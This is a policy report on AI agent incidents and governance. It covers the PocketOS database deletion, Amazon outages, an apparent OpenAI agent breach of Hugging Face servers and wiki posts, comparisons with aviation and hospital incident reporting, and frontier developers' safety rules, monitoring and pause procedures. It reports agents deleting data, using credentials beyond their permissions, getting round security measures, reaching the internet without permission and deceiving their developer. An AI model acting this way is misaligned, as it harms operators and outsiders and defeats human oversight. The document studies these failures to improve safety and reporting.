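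Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also admitted that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have, a problem that staged release is supposed to prevent. The company says it fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

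The note and the public statement may both be accurate, because the note covered a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025 and the statement covered roughly one week. Removing the reference to AI was reasonable if it was wrong, but if it was right, the removal gave the engineers at the meeting less reason to discuss a cause their managers had already identified.

Amazon's response is also disputed. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, told staff to expect "controlled friction" when they changed the most important parts of the site. The new rules covered about 335 systems, according to NDTV. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* lists two-person reviews, compulsory documentation of changes and audits by executives. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The denial could be literally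 true if the requirements apply to everyone who changes the covered systems.

Amazon's managers were meanwhile pushing for speed. They wanted 80% of developers to use the company's AI coding tool every week and tracked how many did, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The company also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Rasmussen expected such pressures to wear down safety margins, though nobody has shown that they caused any of these outages.

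### A deleted television series and the bias in press reports

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*. The story spread quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* put the claim in its headline and reported the broadcaster's denial further down. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) more cautiously phrased its headline as a question.

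The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the series and no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4's programme director blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, but editors had to redo their work, and the premiere moved from November to 2027. Neither TV4 nor the newspaper's anonymous sources have published evidence showing whether an agent had access to the server, but in either case the series lacked a tested backup.

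Even accurate reports can give a misleading picture of agent failures. A deletion that takes seconds, especially if the agent then produces an apology, is more likely to make the news than six months of slightly wrong prices, even if the wrong prices cost the company more. Lemkin and Crane also chose to publicise their losses, but a large company with a similar loss may prefer to say nothing. Failures that an engineer stops in time rarely reach the press.

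Errors also persist after better information is available. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026) records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (OECD, 2026) presents as fact the version that Amazon disputes.

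Many reports also quoted the agent's explanation of its own behaviour. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Cursor's agent listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers to treat such details with caution. A model can produce a plausible explanation on request whether or not it matches what caused the action, so server logs are much better evidence.

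### Whether these are agent failures

Amazon argues that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake. Gizmodo accepted this but replied that it was an agent that made it. The Daily WTF blamed the PocketOS deletion mainly on careless key handling, arguing that nobody should leave such a powerful token where "some junior developer or bumbling AI agent" might find it.

Access control does explain how bad the damage could get. Cursor's agent could not have deleted the volume without the token, and Replit's could not have changed the database without write access. Access is also easier to fix than the agent's behaviour, because a company can change a permission in an afternoon but cannot retrain its supplier's model.

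It gives much less information about how often an engineer or agent will use the excess access. Suppose engineers make 20 changes a day to a live system and agents make 500, and both make one destructive mistake per 10,000 changes. With the same bad settings, the engineers will cause a serious loss about once every 500 days and the agents about once every 20. A permission that did no harm for years can become dangerous just because it is used more often.

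Agents may also make different mistakes from people. An engineer who has a login problem in staging would probably ask a colleague. Few would search unrelated files for another password and use it to delete a storage volume. Abdelwahab argues that people know why they are running a command and tend to stop after a mistake, while an agent may carry on and make things worse. His employer had an interest in blaming the agent, but his description fits what happened at PocketOS.

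Data on incidents per change, for people and agents with similar access, would do much to settle whether agents cause more incidents than people. Amazon probably has such data. It told The Register that it had seen no "compelling evidence" that incidents were more common with AI tools (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*), but it released no figures that others could check.

The phrase "user error" also conflicts with the practice of blameless postmortems. Amazon has a long-established internal review process, Correction of Error, and its review of the Kiro outage may have been fair. But engineers who see their employer publicly blame a user and defend the product may be slower to report their own mistakes with it.

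### What surveys say about control of agents

There is little good evidence on how many companies keep a list of their agents, name an owner for each one or can stop them quickly. Brodie, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, recommends that every agent have a named owner in the business, not just in the IT department. The firm's survey with the Financial Times covered 300 senior executives at organisations with annual revenue above £500 million, in seven markets. It found that 7% had strong AI adoption across the whole organisation and 55% found expanding their use of AI harder than expected, but it does not show how many agents have an owner.

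Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* cites a 2025 IBM report on 600 organisations that had all suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% (about 78) had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that smaller group lacked proper access controls for AI. Readers cannot tell whether such controls made a difference without knowing how many of the other organisations also lacked them. IBM also sells security services. Most breaches involve an attacker, so these figures are weak evidence about agents that do damage unprompted. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker, but the count does not show how often such damage occurs, and Cyera sells protection against it.

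A better survey would ask for things an outsider can check. On 23 April, Crane could have sincerely told a researcher that PocketOS had backups and rules against destructive commands. Asking when somebody last restored a backup, or what each stored token could delete, might have revealed the problem. To find out whether a company can stop its agents, a researcher could time an engineer stopping a harmless one.

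### Whether agents should be on call

In his essay *On-Call is Now Theatre*, the engineer Boris Tane proposed that agents respond first to software alarms, repair what they can and call a person only for problems they cannot solve. Engineers would then be woken less often for simple repairs such as restarting a server. Tane has started a company based on this idea, though he expects most teams not to adopt it.

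In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, expects that some teams will let agents repair live systems and that this will often work. But agents can only do this if they have permission to change the system without asking. Hochstein worries that when a problem is too complex for the agents to fix, they may keep trying repairs that make it worse instead of calling somebody. The engineers who eventually join would then have to work out both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

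He bases his argument on a trade-off in any automatic control. A controller must be more complex to handle a wider range of problems, but that makes it harder for people to understand when it fails. He adds that more capable models may become harder to predict, citing the ways OpenAI's agents got round security measures before the Hugging Face breach. The engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata similarly warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can base further actions on its first mistake.

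None of the cases above is a full example of Hochstein's prediction, but two contain its first step. The agent at PocketOS deleted the volume while trying to fix a login problem. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Tane's plan also depends on the agent recognising when it needs help, but Replit's agent was wrong about something as basic as whether the data could be restored.

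Human responders make mistakes too, especially when they are tired, and agents might handle ordinary alarms better on average. But engineers would be less prepared for the unusual alarms that agents can't resolve. If a team gets 100 alarms a month and agents resolve 98, its engineers handle 24 a year instead of 1,200, and those 24 are the hardest. Bainbridge described this problem, in which operators have to take over without recent practice.

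A team could get much of the benefit with less of this risk by letting agents investigate every alarm but make only reversible repairs, such as restarting a service. It could also have the software call an engineer after the first failed repair, whether or not the agent asks for help. Engineers would still need regular practice at cutting off the agents' access and running the system themselves.

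## Incident reporting in aviation and in AI

Other companies know how PocketOS lost its database because its founder chose to tell them. Until the 1970s, airlines learned about one another's near misses in a similarly haphazard way. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United told its own pilots but had no system for telling those at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces America's aviation reporting system to that crash.

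### How a pilot's report becomes a warning

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason not to confide in the agency that punishes them for breaking its rules. The FAA soon asked NASA, which has no such power over pilots, to run the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

Anyone can file a report, including controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, though airline and air-taxi pilots file about half. For example, a pilot who climbs past the altitude a controller assigned can describe the mistake on a form with a strip at the top for their name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine it with any other reports of the same event and decide whether it needs detailed analysis, and one may phone the pilot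 with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. Analysts remove identifying details from the accounts they select for the public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The strip is the pilot's receipt, and it can protect their licence from suspension. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not use the report against the pilot. If it learns of the mistake another way, it may still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by them in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and evidence of incompetence fall outside this protection, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached. In effect, the FAA has turned the idea of a just culture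 into conditions that a pilot can check before filing. As of 2021, the FAA said that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

When analysts notice a hazard, they alert an organisation that can fix it, though NASA cannot order anyone to act. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings beside a runway, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway's edge. After another alert, an FAA office found that two of its charts showed different directions for waiting aircraft to circle. These were cheap repairs to problems that had not yet hurt anyone and that no accident inquiry would have examined.

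### What the reports have achieved

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight.

NASA's anniversary newsletter calls the number of crashes the system has prevented "unknowable". Flying became much safer over the same 50 years, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. The most direct evidence is how recipients responded to the alerts. NASA (2008) counted 250 replies in which the recipient had acted because of an alert and 101 in which it had started to. In another 89, the recipient had begun to act before the alert arrived, and in 140 it disputed the facts.

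Such disputes are understandable, because a report describes only what one person saw or remembers. The FAA warns users of the database that, apart from the alerts, nobody investigates the reports or verifies their accuracy. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, because it depends partly on how much people fly. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights.

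NASA received an average of 408 reports every working day in 2023, but funding limits how much it can learn from them. The Flight Safety Foundation quoted one of the reporting system's managers as saying that, because funding was flat, staff could select only the top layer of reports for public use.

### What hospitals learned from copying aviation

Hospitals also adopted incident reporting, and researchers can check how much it misses by reading patients' medical records. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department had doctors review the records of a sample of older and disabled patients. The doctors found 293 cases in which medical care had caused harm. Hospital staff had reported 40 of them. The hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy or practice after five.

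Fear of punishment explained only part of the underreporting. The hospitals said that in most of the unreported cases, staff had not thought of the event as reportable, often because they regarded it as an expected complication. An engineer who sees an agent retry a blocked command 40 times may likewise regard that as normal.

The psychologist Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines investigate near-misses, argued in 2016 that health services had copied the practice of collecting reports but neglected the investigation that makes them useful. Managers treated a rising number of reports as a success in itself. Staff who never hear what happened to their reports have little reason to write another, as Boeing's employees told the experts who reviewed the company.

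Because their software records almost everything an agent does, AI companies can search more easily than hospitals for problems that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic did this when it searched 481 million transcripts, much as a hospital might review medical records. But no transcript shows that an engineer approved a change without reading it, or that a manager turned down a request for more monitoring. A company still depends on its staff for information about these decisions.

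### The American guidance of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices from the US agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA). It refers to AI as "super intelligence", the government's preferred term. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say they may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

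The agencies call an agent's significant, uninstructed breach of its limits a "control incident", whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that could have become a control incident but did not. If an attacker tricks an agent by planting instructions on a web page, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so these actions do not count as the main cause of a control incident.

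These definitions cover events that ordinary security rules can overlook. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the harm, such as an unauthorised payment or machine movement. OpenAI's staff had trouble classifying what they saw in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Under the agencies' definition, the agents probably caused a control incident in May by exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, before they harmed any outsider.

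| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

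The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their setup. They recommend a severity scale for incidents and near-misses, regular drills, and a channel for outsiders to report what a company's agents have done to them. Such a channel might have helped the Philadelphia police, but only if they had known which company to contact.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies also want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart work, after hearing about the risks. According to Johnson, many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026. If they are right, the public cases are a small share of the total, just as reported injuries were a small share of all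 injuries in hospitals.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. The guidance includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so it gives a company like Hugging Face no right to be told anything.

Developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also have a private agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of its use as unclear. Such an agreement could close the kind of information gap that existed between United and TWA, but nothing public shows that OpenAI's rivals heard about its agents' messages before July. NIST's *Workshop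 on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists matters that still need work, including how to share incident information and how to divide responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

### What the law required after the Hugging Face breach

Several laws require AI developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" under the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies the deadlines.

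| Rules | What developers should report | Deadline | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Officials said it fell below the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | 72 hours | Probably below the threshold too |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | OpenAI notified the authorities |
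| Federal guidance | Control incidents | No legal duty | Clearly a control incident, though it happened before the guidance |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why a breach of 41 servers might not count as a critical safety incident in California. The law has four categories of such incidents, and three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test intended to provoke that behaviour, and in doing so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

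In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The evidence of deception is stronger now, because the outside investigators later found that the agents had aimed to make their results look legitimate. Arnold and Llerena thought that a greater risk of catastrophe would be the hardest condition to satisfy, since the breach injured nobody and cost relatively little. Their main objection to the law is that it makes reporting depend on deception and catastrophic risk, which a developer often cannot judge until somebody has investigated, and which the report itself might help to establish. They add that even a mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

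The European rules worked better in this case, at least for notifying the authorities. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, points out that the rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

The time allowed for reporting also starts only when a company knows that it has something to report. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the breach until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A duty to report near-misses could have started that period sooner, because OpenAI's responders found agents exchanging messages and probing the network on 27 June. Under California's 15-day limit, a report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the breach began. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have been due on 30 June, leaving a state office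 11 days to understand the report and respond before the breach, which seems too short. The duty might have done more good inside OpenAI, because somebody would have had to describe the messages in writing. The leaders of incident response, who still did not know about the messages on 5 July, would probably have read that description.

### The wiki posts and OpenAI's promise

A less damaging episode at OpenAI exposed the same gap. On 4 September 2026, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises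 a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode did not fit neatly into the EU code's categories of security breach and serious harm. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents and promised a framework within weeks. Company standards can cover events that no law mentions, and a company can change them faster than a legislature can change a law. But the company decides whether an event meets its own criteria. The wiki posts would be a good test of any such standard, because they did little damage and OpenAI would have preferred not to publicise them. A standard that did not require OpenAI to disclose a case like this would add little to what the company already does.

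### Protection for staff who raise concerns

California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowing by employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for a disclosure if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

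The high threshold also limits the law's protection for employees who raise concerns. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring during tests had identified a weakness that later contributed to a real breach, but they might have struggled to show a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with authority to act. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so it might not protect a researcher in a dispute like Tomek Korbak's, whichever account of his dismissal is correct.

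The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous tips. But whistleblower laws mainly help people who accuse their employer of wrongdoing, while a pilot who writes to NASA is usually admitting their own mistake. None of these AI laws offers similar protection to an engineer who let a run continue after an alert and now thinks that was wrong.

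### Proposals for better reporting, and the objections

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and somebody would check that they had done so and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry. Hospitals in the 2012 study lacked this last step for nearly all the injuries.

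*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. Public incident databases seldom contain enough information to tell these causes apart, because they rely on voluntary reports and published material. The paper therefore recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and share them with investigators on request.

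In the PocketOS case, the overly powerful token was a contextual factor, and the agent's decision to use it was probably a cognitive error. Anthropic knew how it had trained the model, Cursor had built the software around it, Railway had the server logs, and PocketOS knew what it had asked for, so a report from any one of them would have been incomplete. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their memo on New York's law, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for reporting along this whole chain. They add that when people run a model on their own computers, its developer may never see what goes wrong. They also criticise laws that select models by the computing power used to train them, because an agent's risk depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where it is used.

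An obvious objection to all of this is the workload. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 produced a near-miss, it would file 100 reports a day. NASA handles four times as many, but it has experienced analysts and a system it has refined for 50 years. A new state office could easily end up like the hospitals, with many reports and few changes. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at first and a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the problem, along with periodic summaries of less urgent events. A severity scale would also help, as long as staff do not use it to classify awkward events as minor.

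Companies also worry that a report may reveal an unrepaired security flaw or a valuable research method. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for clear confidentiality rules, but they criticise state laws that prevent an agency from sharing what it learns with other parts of government. Removing names, as NASA does, would not work as well for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so many readers could guess which one had filed a detailed report.

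Legal exposure may be the strongest reason not to report an incident. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would limit penalties for companies that report early and candidly, but a safe harbour could also let a careless company escape the consequences of harming others. The FAA's terms suggest a reasonable boundary, because they exclude accidents and waive only the regulator's own penalties. Under similar terms, OpenAI could have reported the June messages without fear of a fine, but it would have had no protection from a regulator or Hugging Face over the July breach.

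## How AI developers' safety rules have changed as models improved

Frontier developers began publishing safety rules for themselves well before these reporting laws took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. Each promised to test new models for dangerous abilities and to strengthen its protections as those abilities grew. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the three companies set conditions under which they would halt development and expected to revise their policies as they learned more. They have since tightened some of these rules and loosened others.

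### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. It promised to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model doubled, and to have independent auditors check the results.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this version in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the "High" level could significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have strong protections in place before it releases such a model. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have protections in place during development.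 The company had not yet worked out what those protections would be, and wrote that it would halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

OpenAI made some of its framework's rules stricter and others looser. The 2023 version had a single sentence on models that take harmful actions nobody asked for, whereas the new version requires protection against such actions before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber abilities. However, outsiders would now evaluate a model only when OpenAI decided it warranted deeper testing. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm.

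OpenAI also added a clause about competitors. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer, to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety". But the clause still makes OpenAI's standard depend on that of a less careful developer, and a third company with a similar clause could then lower its safeguards in response to OpenAI's change.

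*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* compares the framework's two versions and credits OpenAI with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. The reviewer's main objection is that safeguards for a High model only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI did not explain how much is sufficient. The reviewer considered the new wording on audits weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored its original promise.

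### The policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to take the precautions required for their level. It could imagine loosening this commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe.

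The second version, in October 2024, gave Anthropic more flexibility in how it met each standard. In a footnote, the company said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic also disclosed some minor breaches of the first version, including finishing a set of tests three days late.

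In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because the company could not rule out that the model needed it. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the level's security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, objected that a company should not lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it. Even so, the protections were stricter than those for any earlier Claude model.

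The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop training more capable models unless Anthropic could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued. Anthropic also separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and promised regular public reports on its models' risks. It would still delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

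Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025 the company added recommended levels of security for dangerous models, but noted that they would do limited good unless other developers adopted them too. In September 2025 it extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list.

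### Learning or erosion

The companies mostly describe these revisions as lessons from experience. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that experience had clarified how to rank risks, and that more frequent releases required tests it could run at scale. Some changes fit this description well. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in its safety work. A rule that uses computing power to decide when to test also becomes less useful when models can gain new abilities with less extra training.

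Others think the rules have gradually weakened. Chris Painter of METR told Time that he understood the third version of Anthropic's rules but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" and says the company sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

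The timing of a rule change helps to show whether a company is learning from experience or letting its standards erode. A company gains little by loosening a rule long before the rule could affect it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before it had to meet it, which looks more like erosion, whatever the merits of the new wording. Painter's worry resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. Developers can also change their rules without the agreement of anyone outside the company, whereas a programme manager under SUBSAFE needs the engineering office's permission.

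### The first model at the Critical level

OpenAI first had to consider applying its halt rule in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, its next model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development.

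On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it rated Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

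OpenAI therefore acted before it was certain, even though this set back its research. After the Hugging Face breach, staff had reviewed the paused research tasks one by one to decide which could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

But OpenAI followed the wording of its rule only loosely. The rule was to halt further development until the company had specified the controls a Critical model needed, but OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and on 18 August 2026 it was still planning the update. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the required controls by then, but it had written the rule, decided what would satisfy it and judged that its own work did.

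Part of the evidence for release came from a test based on the breach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a setting where they could attack surrounding systems instead. When the models were tested without the safeguards included in customers' versions, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But the reviewer of the 2025 framework had warned that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a model that might act differently outside them.

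The framework also had little bearing on the July breach. OpenAI had written it mainly for models it planned to release or use widely inside the company, and the research model that did most of the damage was only being tested. Strict compliance with the published framework might therefore not have prevented the breach. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that monitoring had not covered the model because the company underestimated what it could do.

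### How OpenAI now stops a run

Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools, including in everyday internal work.

Suppose the monitoring system detects at 2 a.m. that an agent in a training run has started to probe a network. The first warning comes from small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. Larger automated investigators then examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes, or by 2.30 a.m. in this example. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another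 30 minutes that the alert is false. To pause it, they would use Control Room, the central system described earlier, at about 3 a.m. It halts the model's output within 35 seconds.

An hour is short compared with the days-long Hugging Face breach, but long compared with the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its database. Preventing faster harm depends on isolating the computing environment and limiting the agent's permissions. The 35 seconds cover only the last step, so a faster off switch would save very little time unless people decided sooner to use it.

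OpenAI has since come to rely less on people at this stage. Under guidelines it published in late September, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. By November, a training job would stop automatically if monitoring software found that the model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training now takes place offline, so it takes little human interpretation to see that such a connection means something has gone wrong.

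### Who may restart it

The September guidelines also cover the decision to start or continue a run. They are part of OpenAI's attempt to introduce safety cases. The fullest description comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- The training team writes a structured argument that the run is safe, covering the model's alignment, the isolation of its environment and the monitoring.
- Somebody from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
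- Senior leaders review the argument. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- If a new problem undermines the argument, such as a newly discovered security flaw, OpenAI immediately begins the process of pausing every affected run.

The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. As with executives' bonuses at Boeing, the effect will depend on how much weight safety is given relative to speed. The head of safety's veto is a clearer change. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders could reject an internal safety group's recommendations, whereas under the guidelines the head of safety alone could stop a run. But all the reviewers work for a company that wants the run to go ahead, and a head of safety who used the veto often might not keep the job. OpenAI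 has partly addressed this by giving its board's safety committee and auditors access to the safety case.

OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system in a given context. A training run does not fit this description well, because the system changes throughout the run and may end with abilities nobody has tested. A safety case for a training run therefore has to rely more on the isolation and monitoring around the model, and staff have to revise it during the run.

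In November, OpenAI also said that a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review helps close a gap in the older framework, which OpenAI had designed mainly around deployment.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause began 23 days after the company restarted its large run under the new security requirements. In August it had described controls meant to prevent any single failure from giving a model unauthorised internet access, but these were evidently incomplete or insufficient.

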